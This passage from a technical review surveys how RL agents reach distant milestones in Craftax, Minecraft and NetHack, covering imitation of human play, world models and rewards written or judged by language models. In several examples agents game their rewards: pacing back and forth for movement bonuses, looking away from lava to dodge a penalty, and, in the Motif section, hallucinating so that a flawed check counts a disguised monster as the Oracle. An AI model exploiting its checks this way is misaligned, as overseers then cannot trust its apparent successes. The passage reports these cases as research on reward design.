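Craftax lets researchers study the spacing of milestones with far more experience. Its easier version, Craftax-Classic, closely copies Crafter. Matthews and colleagues found that PPO with a recurrent network, which has a memory, reached about 90% of the maximum reward in Craftax-Classic in a billion steps. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a world model to reach 67% after only a million steps, compared with 53% for DreamerV3.

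The full version of Craftax was much harder. Matthews and colleagues divided its achievements into four difficulty classes, and none of their agents made progress in the two hardest within a billion steps. The best agent, again PPO with a recurrent network, regularly entered the first dungeon floor but almost never reached the second. Training it for ten billion steps barely helped. One of the researchers, who knew the rules well and could pause before each action, completed every achievement after about five hours of play.

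Cornelisse also used PPO with a recurrent network. The policy that earned 71% of the maximum return after 20 billion steps learned to make armour and cast fireballs, then reached level 6, the fire realm. Doubling the experience is unlikely to explain the difference, since going from one billion to ten billion steps had helped so little. A more generous list of rewards doesn't seem to explain it either, since the maximum return is the same as in 2024. The earlier agents probably stalled because of how they were trained rather than because the milestones were too far apart, so an agent that stops improving is weak evidence that its reward is too sparse.

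Cornelisse's measurements also help explain how a list of milestones can work when most of them are initially out of reach. An untrained network missed 53 achievements in 1,000 episodes, but the agent doesn't need to find those with a random policy. Once it has learned to collect wood and make a pickaxe, it spends more time in places where it can find stone, and so on.

Cornelisse uses the term *reachability* to describe which new achievements the agent is likely to stumble on, given what it has learned so far. A milestone is useful if the current policy sometimes reaches it by accident. Which milestones meet this condition can change during training, so one can't judge a list of milestones by how a random policy does on it.

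With much more experience, a random policy may still reach an achievement that never appeared in 1,000 episodes. If episodes lasted 10,000 steps, 20 billion steps would be two million episodes. An achievement that happens by chance once in 100,000 episodes would then happen about 20 times.

But a single unlikely step between milestones can still account for most of the experience the agent needs. If one step in the thirteen-step example had a chance of 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100, the total with milestone rewards would rise from about 1,300 episodes to about a million, and making the other twelve steps easier would hardly change it. A designer should therefore add milestones where the agent gets stuck, but it is hard to know in advance where that will be.

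Some researchers try to keep the next challenge within reach by changing the game world. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) propose having large pretrained models write variations of Craftax as code, to give the agent a sequence of worlds it can learn from. But practice in altered worlds doesn't always carry over to ordinary ones. In one experiment by Matthews and colleagues, a program rearranged the tiles of existing levels. Agents collected diamonds in more than 30% of episodes on the rearranged levels, but in 7% on ordinary levels.

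### From the diamond towards the dragon

DreamerV3's list of milestones ended with the diamond, and its version of MineRL had no route to the Nether. Kanitscheider and colleagues' list of 107 items included everything a player needs for a Nether portal, but nothing from the Nether. Neither experiment therefore tested whether an agent trained from scratch could get any further towards the dragon.

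A designer could easily extend the list with milestones such as a lit portal, a blaze rod, an Ender pearl and an Eye of Ender, but the gaps between them would be wider than most of those on the way to a diamond. For example, an agent would earn nothing for building half a portal frame, or for finding a fortress and dying there, unless the designer added rewards for those too.

Longer episodes would also use more training steps per attempt. DreamerV3's 100 million steps allow about 2,800 half-hour episodes, but only about 140 ten-hour episodes. Ten hours would be quick for a first completion, since the median for ordinary players is 45 hours.

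The amount of experience that worked in Craftax would be hard to collect in Minecraft. On one machine, Matthews and colleagues measured about 267,000 steps a second for Craftax and 133 for MineRL. At those speeds, Cornelisse's 20 billion steps would take 21 hours in Craftax and almost five years in MineRL. Running many machines in parallel could shorten this, and so could starting with an agent that already knows how people play, because it would need less experience.

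## Training that starts from recordings of human play

An agent that trains from scratch has to reach each reward by chance before it can learn from it. Minecraft players already know how to reach most of those rewards, and many publish videos of themselves doing it. An agent that first learns to copy such recordings may reach rewards often enough to improve further through reinforcement learning.

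### Why copying helps

The usual way to copy human play is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the recorded player's next action from what the player had seen so far. Its update is almost the same as in policy-gradient methods, except that it takes the actions from the recording and multiplies every gradient by 1 instead of by the return. The network therefore learns from every frame, whether or not a reward follows.

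Starting from human play helps from the first step, because people hold the attack button down long enough to break a block and a random policy almost never does. Collecting a log from a tree directly ahead requires holding the button for 60 consecutive game updates. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) put a random policy's chance of doing this at (1/2)⁶⁰.

A cloned policy reproduces what people usually do rather than pursuing a goal. In the recordings that Baker and colleagues used, players pressed nothing 35% of the time. Early versions of the cloned agent were often idle more than 95% of the time, so the researchers removed idle frames from the training data.

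### The MineRL diamond competitions

In *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, Guss, Codel and Hofmann (2019) proposed a contest to test how much recordings of human play can reduce the amount an agent needs to play. Teams had to train an agent to mine a diamond, using a dataset of more than 60 million frames of human play (over 800 hours). The agent could play for only 8 million steps, or about 110 hours. In the final round the organisers retrained every entry from random weights, with different textures in the game, to catch teams that had written the behaviour by hand.

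An entry's score was its average reward per episode. Because the rewards roughly double from item to item, an agent that obtains every item up to a stone pickaxe scores 99 for the episode, while one that continues all the way to a diamond scores 1,571.

| Competition | Best score | Winning method | Diamonds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 61.61 | Q-learning on a mixture of human and own experience, split into subtasks | None |
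| 2020 | 39.55 | A separate policy for each stage, trained on recordings and play | None |
| 2021, research track | 76.97 | A policy that switches between subtask policies, with imitation | None |
| 2021, unrestricted track | 645.55 | PPO with hand-designed actions and rewards | In 21 of 100 episodes |

The recordings helped under the sample limit. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes the top nine entries of 2019. The first seven learned from human play, and the last two didn't. The runner-up scored 42.41 with an agent that never played the game during training. The teams also differed in many other ways, but the organisers' reference methods for 2020 show the same pattern. The two that used recordings scored 2.94 and 2.39, while two forms of Q-learning without them scored 0.42 and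 0.11. A log is worth 1 point, so the Q-learning agents usually failed to collect even one.

Scores fell in 2020 partly because the organisers disguised the actions and the inventory as lists of meaningless numbers. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) reports that many teams responded by sorting the recorded human actions into about 100 clusters and letting the agent choose among those. Using the recordings this way also helps exploration, because the agent no longer wastes attempts on key combinations that nobody uses. An entry with a score of 72.51 originally won that year, but the organisers later disqualified it for breaking the rules.

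Agents in the competitions first obtained diamonds in 2021, when the organisers added a track without these restrictions. The winning team designed 20 useful actions, blocked some of them when they made no sense, and trained for 2.5 billion frames, about 300 times the limit in the other track. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) mentions no human recordings in its account of this entry. An agent with hand-written knowledge and a lot of practice therefore got further than agents with 800 hours of recordings and little practice.

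Kanervisto and colleagues blame the slow progress on the rarity of the important actions as well as on the limits. An agent has to craft a wooden pickaxe only once per episode, when it has the right materials and a crafting table in front of it. It therefore gets few chances to learn this in 450 episodes, the most that the limit allowed. A programmer can write this behaviour as a single if-then rule. Finding and chopping a tree is easy to learn but hard to program. The runner-up in the unrestricted track used an agent that learned to chop trees by imitation and was programmed to do everything else. The agent mined a diamond in 10% of episodes.

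### Video PreTraining

Recording players is expensive, but the web already has hundreds of thousands of hours of Minecraft video. Behavioural cloning also needs the keys that the player pressed, which a video doesn't include, so Baker and colleagues trained a second network to infer the key presses from the footage.

They paid people to play while a program logged their key presses and mouse movements, and used 1,962 hours of this to train an inverse dynamics model. This network infers the action at each frame of a video from the frames before and after it. Having the later frames makes this much easier than the policy's task. If the inventory screen opens in the next frame, for example, the player almost certainly pressed the inventory key, but the earlier frames alone would not have made that certain. The model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly in recordings that were not used to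 train it. A later test suggested that 100 hours of logged play, costing about $2,000, would have worked nearly as well.

The researchers then collected about 270,000 hours of video, using searches such as "minecraft survival for beginners". They kept the 70,000 hours that showed ordinary survival play without logos or a picture of the player's face. The inverse dynamics model labelled this video with actions, and behavioural cloning on the labelled video took nine days on 720 graphics cards.

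The cloned policy chopped trees, swam, hunted animals and sometimes made a crafting table. It averaged 0.19 tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After further cloning on videos from the first minutes of a new game, it made 2.5 times as many tables. The researchers call the result the early-game model.

Finally, they trained a half-size version of the network by reinforcement learning. The goal was to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds, within ten minutes. They rewarded each item on the way, with larger rewards for later items. Training lasted six days on 80 graphics cards and 56,719 processors, and covered about 25 years of play. The table compares four runs with the same list of rewards.

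| Starting policy | Penalty for drifting from it | Average reward | What the agent learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | No | Almost 0 | Some sticks from breaking leaves, no reliable logs |
| Cloned from all videos | Yes | About 13 | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | Yes | About 25 | The whole sequence |
| Early-game model | No | At most 4 | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

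The best agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The corresponding figures for the paid players, who were given the same goal and ten minutes, were 57%, 15% and 12%. The agent was about as good as the players at finding diamonds but much worse at turning them into a pickaxe.

The first two runs used the same reward, so the difference in their results is strong evidence that copying human play can solve an exploration problem that milestone rewards alone do not. DreamerV3 did find diamonds from scratch with milestone rewards, but it had simplified crafting and blocks that broke within a few steps. Each run in the table happened only once, though a gap between almost nothing and 13 is unlikely to be due to chance.

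The second and third runs differed only in the extra cloning, which used a subset of the same videos. Without it, the agent got stuck at smelting iron. Baker and colleagues think the first cloned policy was so unlikely to smelt an ingot, even with the materials, that reinforcement learning had no successes to reinforce.

### The penalty for drifting

The last row of the table shows a problem that agents trained from scratch don't have. Reinforcement learning changes the whole network to earn current rewards, which can erase skills that would earn rewards only later. The cloned policy was trained on recordings of people using furnaces, so it may have had some ability to smelt iron. But nothing rewarded it for keeping that ability while it was learning to collect logs more reliably.

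To protect these skills, Baker and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L = ρ · KL(π₀, π)

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the cloned policy, π is the policy in training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much their action probabilities differ. The weight ρ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% at each of about 4,000 updates, to roughly 0.03 by the end. The agent therefore stayed close to human behaviour at first and could depart from it more as it gained experience.

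The penalty replaced the usual bonus for random choices. When an agent can't tell which action is best, the bonus pushes it towards pressing keys at random, whereas the penalty pushes it towards what a person would do. This makes exploration much more effective in a game where random keypresses almost never achieve anything. Without the penalty, the agent never got beyond the four items that the early-game model could already get. The researchers tried five learning rates for that run and used the best, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the failure.

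### Dreamer 4

Baker and colleagues needed recordings and also 25 years of play. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tried to do without the play. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned only from the 2,541 hours of logged play that Baker and colleagues had released. It never touched the real game until its final test. Training had three phases:

1. A world model learned to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's actions.
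2. The researchers added outputs for actions and rewards to this network. It learned to copy the players and to predict when they would earn a reward.
3. The policy practised inside the world model. The model generated what the agent would see, predicted its rewards, and penalised it for drifting from the cloned policy.

The practice sessions started from moments in the recordings, so an agent could practise with an iron pickaxe deep underground even though it could rarely have got there itself. Go-Explore gets a similar benefit by restoring saved games, but Dreamer 4 needed only video of a person playing in those situations.

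To check that Dreamer 4's model had learned the game's rules, a person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. However, the memory of Dreamer 4's model covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason.

In the real game, the agent used an ordinary mouse and keyboard and had an hour per episode. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 episodes in which each version obtained a given item.

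| Item | Cloning from scratch | Cloning from Gemma 3 | Cloning from the world model, no task prompts | Cloning from the world model | Dreamer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 97.3 | 98.5 | 92.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 95.7 | 98.3 | 91.6 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 93.5 | 97.2 | 90.6 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 95.0 | 97.7 | 90.1 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5 | 94.1 | 77.3 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
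| Cobblestone | 83.9 | 91.6 | 77.4 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 38.4 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 46.3 | 22.0 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 16.2 | 42.4 | 28.0 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 1.2 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 0.1 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Comparing the last two columns shows the effect of practice inside the world model. Practice made almost no difference to the early items, but it raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to get one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The diamonds came from just seven episodes, which took 20.7 minutes on average, or nearly 25,000 actions. Seven successes with practice and none without it are decent evidence of an improvement, but the success rate for diamonds is uncertain.

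Learning to predict video also helped. Cloning that started from the world model did better than cloning that started from Gemma 3, a general model that Google had trained on far more text and images. Cloning from scratch did much worse than either. Part of that gap may come from the data, because the world model was trained on all the recordings and the version from scratch was trained only on the relevant parts.

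Practice in the real game seems far more effective where it is possible. The best agent of Baker and colleagues found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes, compared with 0.7% of hour-long ones for Dreamer 4, though the comparison is rough because that agent also had the web videos. Learning from recordings alone can fail when rewards are sparse. *Semantic World Models* (2025) reports that an earlier Dreamer succeeded 1.33% of the time on three robot tasks when it had only recordings and sparse rewards. It reached 100% when it could act for itself, got dense rewards and always started from the same position, but the test doesn't separate the effects of these three changes.

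### Where the milestones went

Dreamer 4 received no reward from the game, but it had a list of milestones. The recordings include data on events, such as a player mining a log or crafting a furnace. Hafner and colleagues turned these events into rewards for 20 separate tasks and trained the network to predict those rewards.

In the final test, the agent also received a fixed sequence of 25 prompts, which begins with mining 10 logs and crafting 20 planks and ends with mining diamonds. This sequence gives the agent more of the route than DreamerV3's 12 rewards did, because it includes quantities and continues to guide the agent after training.

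The table shows that, among the policies cloned from the world model, the one without task prompts made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of episodes and the one with them in 16.9%. This is a bigger gain than the one from practising in the world model. A policy that copies people without information about their goals has nothing directing it to look for iron once it has a stone pickaxe.

Baker and colleagues also kept a milestone list, which they wrote by working backwards from the diamond pickaxe. They describe the resulting reward as still sparse, since people often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. They also call it deceptive in places. Once the agent has a wooden pickaxe, digging straight down is the quickest way to earn the reward for cobblestone, but it takes the agent away from the crafting table it needs to make the next item, a stone pickaxe.

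Neither team reports what happens when a cloned policy is rewarded only for the final item. Hafner and colleagues did run a version of the early-game model for 1,000 hour-long episodes without further training, and it never made a wooden pickaxe. This suggests that a reward for the diamond pickaxe alone would have given it nothing to learn from. Recordings made the steps between milestones much easier to explore, but these experiments give no reason to think that recordings make the milestones unnecessary.

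### Recordings from other games

Most tasks lack Minecraft's enormous supply of recordings. *SIMA 2* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, tests whether recordings from other games can help instead. The researchers started with a small version of the language model Gemini, which also accepts images. They trained it mainly on recordings of people playing games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim, and then used reinforcement learning on short tasks in those games. They kept Minecraft out of both stages. The agent sees the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard.

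The agent completed at least some attempts at 26 of 50 kinds of short Minecraft tasks from MineDojo. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, which also learned from recordings but was not built on Gemini, completed only two, collecting dirt and fighting spiders. People who had played other video games but not Minecraft succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 of the tasks. The researchers warn against comparing the agent too closely with people, because people tended to run out of time and the agent tended to search badly.

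Knowledge about games was not enough by itself. Without training on recordings, two Gemini models succeeded at only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the games and research environments used for training. SIMA 1 was trained on recordings but lacked Gemini's knowledge, and it did badly in Minecraft. The agent seems to have needed both, although SIMA 2 also differed from SIMA 1 in its reinforcement learning. Gemini had almost certainly encountered plenty of text and pictures about Minecraft, so the agent already knew about the game even though it hadn't practised playing it. The Minecraft tasks were also short, such as mining coal or killing a zombie, so the results are little evidence of how the agent would do on a chain of thirteen steps.

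### Past the diamond

None of these agents got further than a diamond pickaxe. The Gemini agents that killed the dragon in 2026 never saw the screen or pressed a key. They acted by writing short programs, as Faldor and colleagues describe, and so avoided the problem of control.

Researchers are still working on agents that play the way people do. *GROW* (2026) trains an agent that sees only the screen, using a form of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. If every attempt in a group fails, the agent learns nothing from the comparison, so this method also depends on a starting policy that sometimes succeeds. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) adds a stage that trains the agent on facts about Minecraft's blocks, creatures and recipes before it learns to act.

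Researchers have started to use the dragon as a test for such long tasks. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) uses two tasks. The first has ten milestones and ends with a diamond. The second adds fourteen more milestones and ends with the dragon's death.

Recordings may contain few examples of those later milestones, since videos for beginners probably show a great deal of tree chopping and very little of the End. Hafner and colleagues trained a world model on video from all three dimensions but gave it the players' actions only for the Overworld. On a scale where 0% is a model trained without any actions and 100% is one trained with all of them, its predictions for the Nether and the End scored 76% or 80%, depending on the measure. So a world model may need only video of the End, without key presses, to predict what an agent's actions would do there. The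 experiment tested only these predictions, and no agent tried to fight the dragon inside the model.

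## Experiments in which a language or video model supplies the reward

DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 and the agent that made diamond pickaxes depended on milestones that researchers chose by hand. Choosing them takes time and knowledge of the game. Models trained on text and video from the internet already hold much of the knowledge a designer would use, so researchers have tried to get rewards from these models instead. A model can score video of the agent against a description of the task, write a program that calculates the reward, or pick the better of two events.

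### Scoring video against a sentence

Fan and colleagues trained a model called MineCLIP on 640,000 clips of 16 seconds each, sampled from narrated Minecraft videos on YouTube and paired with what the narrator was saying at the time. One network turns a clip into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a sentence. Training makes the two lists more similar when the clip and sentence come from the same pair, and less similar when they don't. The similarity of the lists then measures how well any video matches any sentence.

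To train an agent to milk a cow, the researchers rewarded it at every step according to how closely its latest 16 frames matched a description of the task. On tasks where the game could confirm success, they added a reward for succeeding. The agents also practised copying their own highest-scoring attempts. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Reward for success only | Hand-written reward | MineCLIP plus success |
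| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milk a cow | 0.0 | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Hunt a cow | 0.3 | 48.3 | 83.5 |
| Shear a sheep | 0.0 | 52.3 | 12.1 |
| Hunt a sheep | 0.3 | 41.9 | 8.1 |
| Fight a spider | 47.8 | 87.5 | 80.5 |
| Fight a zombie | 8.8 | 49.8 | 47.3 |
| Fight a pigman | 0.0 | 13.6 | 1.6 |
| Fight an Enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP competitive with the hand-written rewards because a statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.40). With only eight tasks and large gaps in both directions, the test could easily miss a real difference. MineCLIP averaged 37% and the hand-written rewards averaged 45%. Still, the hand-written rewards used data from inside the game, while MineCLIP used only the screen image.

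The researchers also tried the original CLIP, a similar model with no special training on Minecraft. Agents trained with CLIP's reward never succeeded at any of the eight tasks, even the spider fight, which agents often won when rewarded only for success. A misleading dense reward can therefore be worse than a sparse one. Fan and colleagues suspect that CLIP's reward was misleading because Minecraft's blocky animals look too different from real ones.

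MineCLIP can mislead an agent too. Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, found that its score is similarly high whenever the target is in view, whatever the agent is doing. An agent that stands and looks at a cow may therefore earn about as much as one that is milking it. They trained a new version whose score depends on how large the target appears on the screen, since an agent usually has to approach something before it can use it. They report that agents learned better with this version. But closeness is again a designer's guess about what counts as progress. It can guide an agent to a cow, but not to a Nether fortress that isn't in view yet. In the dragon fight, it could reward the agent for approaching the dragon too early, since most players should deal with the healing crystals first.

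MineCLIP bases the reward on a sentence describing the task instead of a hand-written formula. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes scores of this kind as noisy and heavily dependent on how the task is worded. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports that rewarding something the agent hasn't done hurts training more than failing to reward something it has done.

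MineCLIP's score also depends only on the last 16 frames, so it doesn't reflect earlier steps in a long task. Fan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, having a language model write a guide to the task, in effect a milestone list, and using one step at a time as the sentence.

### Writing the reward as a program

A reward written as code has the advantage that people, or another model, can read it and correct it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, used the language model GPT-4 in three roles:

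1. The designer receives a description of the task and writes a Python function that calculates the reward. The function can use the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, changes in the inventory, the agent's health and its past positions.
2. The critic checks the code for errors and for mismatches with the designer's stated plan. It can send the code back up to three times.
3. After an agent has trained with the reward, the trajectory analyser examines the last 32 steps of ten failed attempts and suggests causes. The designer then revises the function.

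The researchers fixed the size of the rewards in advance. GPT-4 writes one function for final outcomes, such as success or death, and one for progress along the way, and only the signs of their outputs count:

R = sgn(outcome) + 0.1 · sgn(progress)

This keeps each reward small, but small rewards can still add up. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Li and colleagues used, an agent that collects 0.1 at every step forever earns a return of 10, while success adds only 1.

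The revisions for the diamond search show how the loop deals with such problems. An early reward for movement led the agent to walk back and forth, so the designer rewarded reaching unvisited places instead. Agents then kept dying in lava, and the designer added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent responded by looking up or down, which kept lava out of view but also prevented it from exploring. A further revision restricted the angle of its view, and the agent learned to turn away from lava and keep searching.

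Li and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, the agent started deep underground with an iron pickaxe and had 60,000 steps to get close to diamond ore. In the others, it had 2,000 steps to reach a tree or a cow on a plain, where trees are rare. They gave the agents basic skills beforehand by cloning 153 hours of recorded play. The recordings came from GITM, an agent that combines a language model's plans with hand-written controls. These were the success rates in percent:

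| Method | Diamond ore | Tree | Cow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloned policy, no further training | 38.9 | 2.5 | 22.4 |
| Sparse reward | 0.5 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| Curiosity bonus | 39.3 | 45.8 | 13.7 |
| Imitating its own best attempts | 39.7 | 42.5 | 23.5 |
| MineCLIP | 40.5 | 65.6 | 44.9 |
| Auto MC-Reward | 45.2 | 73.4 | 56.3 |

Training with the sparse reward almost destroyed the cloned policy's ability to find diamonds. Agents often got stuck looking upwards, unable to break the blocks around them. MineCLIP helped a lot with trees, which stand out on a plain, but hardly helped underground, where most views look alike.

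With GPT-4's first attempts at a reward, written by the designer alone, agents found diamond ore 35.1% of the time, less than the cloned policy managed without further training. Adding the critic raised this to 40.5%, and adding the analyser as well raised it to 45.2%. The critic can catch errors such as a penalty for "magma" when the game calls the block "lava".

Auto MC-Reward takes over part of the design work. The task description didn't mention lava, but the program used failed attempts to identify it as a danger. People still decided what data the reward function could use, how large the rewards were and what counted as success. They also outlined the task as exploring horizontally, facing the diamond and approaching it.

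The longest test was the whole route from an empty inventory to a diamond. Li and colleagues separately improved the agent's ability to get logs, cobblestone, iron ore and diamonds. Success on the full route rose from 28.8% to 36.5% in forests, and from 0% to 28.1% on plains. The cloned policy had already learned the order of the steps, so this shows that model-written rewards can improve weak steps in a known sequence, but not that they can help an agent discover the sequence. GITM reached 55%, though it had information about surrounding blocks that the trained agent lacked.

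The analyser would work less well on a longer task. Its 32 steps cover 1.6 seconds of play, which is enough to link a death to lava but not to a decision made an hour earlier. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can't diagnose failures such as walking in circles for a long time.

*Eureka* (2023) describes another reward-writing method, which relies more on search. A language model reads the environment's code and writes several reward functions, an agent trains with each, and the program keeps the best and has the model improve it. To pick the best, the program needs a human-supplied measure of success. If that measure were the number of dragon kills, every early candidate would score zero and the program couldn't choose between them, so the sparse reward would hinder the search for a reward function as well as the agent's learning.

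*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview, points out that writing a reward as code also requires a description of the game in terms the code can use, such as inventories and distances. The overview adds that models may write good rewards for simulated robots partly because similar code is already online.

### What newer models change

Wang and colleagues tested more recent models on small grid puzzles. In one puzzle, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. PPO succeeded 2.3% of the time without extra rewards and 58.3% with a reward function that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in one attempt. The 58.3% is an average over functions that nearly always worked and functions that mostly failed. In one failed function, a bonus of 0.02 for each forward move taught the agent to walk in circles, and it solved the puzzle about 5% of the time. Up to three rounds of revision based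 on short training runs raised the success rate to 97.6%, close to the 100% achieved with a hand-written reward.

On a harder puzzle, revision raised success from 31.2% to 86.7%, compared with 29.2% for the hand-written reward. But the revision prompt also contained a list of common mistakes in reward design. When the researchers removed all such advice and gave the model only the training results, success was 11.5%. With the list but no diagnosis of the particular failure, it was 70.7%. Much of the apparent learning from feedback therefore came from advice that people had put in the prompt.

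Wang and colleagues then gave the model the full advice from the start, so that the runs with revision differed only in the feedback. With revision, Claude Opus 5 rose from 84.2% to 99.9% on the harder puzzle, while Haiku fell from 52.1% to 46.5%. None of the six comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. A stronger model seems to need less help, though this is very uncertain with ten runs per comparison.

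In the main experiment, which used Haiku, none of the rewards, including the hand-written ones, produced more than 0.8% success on longer puzzles, where the agent also had to move a ball out of the way or cross six rooms. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues for splitting a task into short subtasks, because a single reward function for a whole task becomes too complex.

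### Judging events in NetHack

Progress is often easier to recognise than to define. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to NetHack, where about 10–20% of screens show a short message such as "The door opens." They collected messages from agents at different stages of training and showed them in pairs to the language model Llama 2, which chose the message in each pair that suggested more progress, or neither.

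The researchers then trained a small network to give each message a score r that reproduces these choices:

P(a preferred to b) = eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᵇ⁾)

If the scores of two messages differ by 1, for example, the formula predicts that the model will choose the higher one 73% of the time. During play, the agent receives a reward of r/Nᵝ for a message, where N counts how often the message has appeared in the episode and β sets how quickly the reward shrinks. Messages with low scores earn nothing. Dividing by Nᵝ reduces the reward for opening the same door again and again. The language model makes all its judgments before the agent starts training, so it adds no computation to each step.

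An agent trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than an agent trained on the game score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. The agent trained on the score rushed down the dungeon for gold and new levels, where stronger monsters killed it. Agents trained with Motif's reward fought more monsters, gained experience and lived longer. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the reward also helps with credit assignment. It rewards events that usually come before a discovery, such as a door opening, so the agent doesn't have to work out that opening the door led to the discovery.

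The prompt still contained some design, since it mentioned killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the dungeon as signs of good play. Agents did well without these hints but better with them. A follow-up, *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024), lists the same three in its prompt. Changing one sentence of the prompt could also change how an agent played. Compared with a prompt without hints, stating a preference for gold led to 106% more gold, and stating one for combat led to 150% more kills, but stating one for going down the dungeon led to only 17% more descents. With Motif, a designer writes a sentence instead of a formula, which takes much less work but gives less control over the result.

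The most striking example came from a task with a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Agents given both the task's reward and Motif's succeeded about 30% of the time, and no earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. But the agents almost never left the first level. They waited, sometimes for thousands of turns, until they met a monster called a yellow mold, then killed it and ate its corpse, which makes a character hallucinate and see monsters as other creatures. The agents then stayed near a monster without attacking it until it happened to look like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as finding the Oracle.

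The mistake was in the hand-written check, not in the language model's judgments. An agent trained only on the task's reward never found this trick, but it didn't learn to do anything else useful on the task either. Motif's reward taught agents to survive and fight, and those skills let them exploit the flaw. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, because the two rewards caused the problem only in combination. When they changed the check to reject hallucinations, agents still found the real Oracle, though less often. When they instead left the flawed check in place and reworded the prompt with almost the same meaning, agents went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle. A designer could hardly have predicted this change in behavior from the two prompts.

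Like methods that learn from recordings, Motif also needs data that covers enough of the game. Its messages came from agents that had trained for up to a billion steps on the game score, and Klissarov and colleagues assume that such a collection is broad enough. For the dragon task, it would be hard to ensure that the data covered enough of the End.

### Comparing screenshots in Minecraft

Newer models can make similar judgments from images, without messages. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini 2.0 Flash pairs of Minecraft screenshots and asked which was closer to the goal. Gemini was right 76–82% of the time on four tasks. Choosing by MineCLIP's scores was right 39–56% of the time, about as good as guessing.

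Chen and colleagues trained two networks on Gemini's choices. One scores a single screenshot, much as Motif scores a message. The other compares the current screenshot with one from 16 steps earlier and gives +1 for progress, −1 for the reverse and 0 if its confidence is low. The agent's reward is an average of the two networks' outputs. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Success only | Hand-written reward | MineCLIP | Gemini's comparisons |
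| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fight a spider | 84 | 99 | 11 | 85 |
| Milk a cow | 37 | 38 | 31 | 95 |
| Shear a sheep | 47 | 67 | 20 | 70 |
| Hunt a cow | 15 | 58 | 9 | 52 |

Each figure comes from the best moments of three training runs with five test episodes each, so only the largest differences are informative. MineCLIP does far worse here than in the original experiment, and worse than a reward for success alone. Chen and colleagues' MineCLIP agents did not copy high-scoring attempts and received no reward from the game for success. The original results probably depended a good deal on the copying and the game reward.

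Rewarding progress between screenshots can teach behaviours that scoring single screenshots can't. In one test, an agent had to keep moving clockwise around a ring, and it learned to do this only when the reward came from comparing screenshots. No potential function could reward that behaviour, since the potential returns to its starting value after every lap. For the same reason, rewards based on such comparisons aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

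### Choosing goals and building chains of them

Judging or scoring progress requires a goal, and some researchers have a model choose the goal too. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method called ELLM, which gives a language model a description of the agent's situation and prompts it to suggest sensible goals. The agent earns a reward when a description of what it has just done resembles one of those goals. In Crafter, ELLM agents reached about six achievements per episode without access to the game's list of achievements, compared with nine for agents whose suggested goals came from that list.

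*OMNI* (2023) addresses the problem that an agent could learn far more tasks than are worth learning. It uses a language model to choose the interesting tasks from those the agent can make progress on. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the model also writes new tasks as code and compares each with similar earlier tasks to check that it adds something new.

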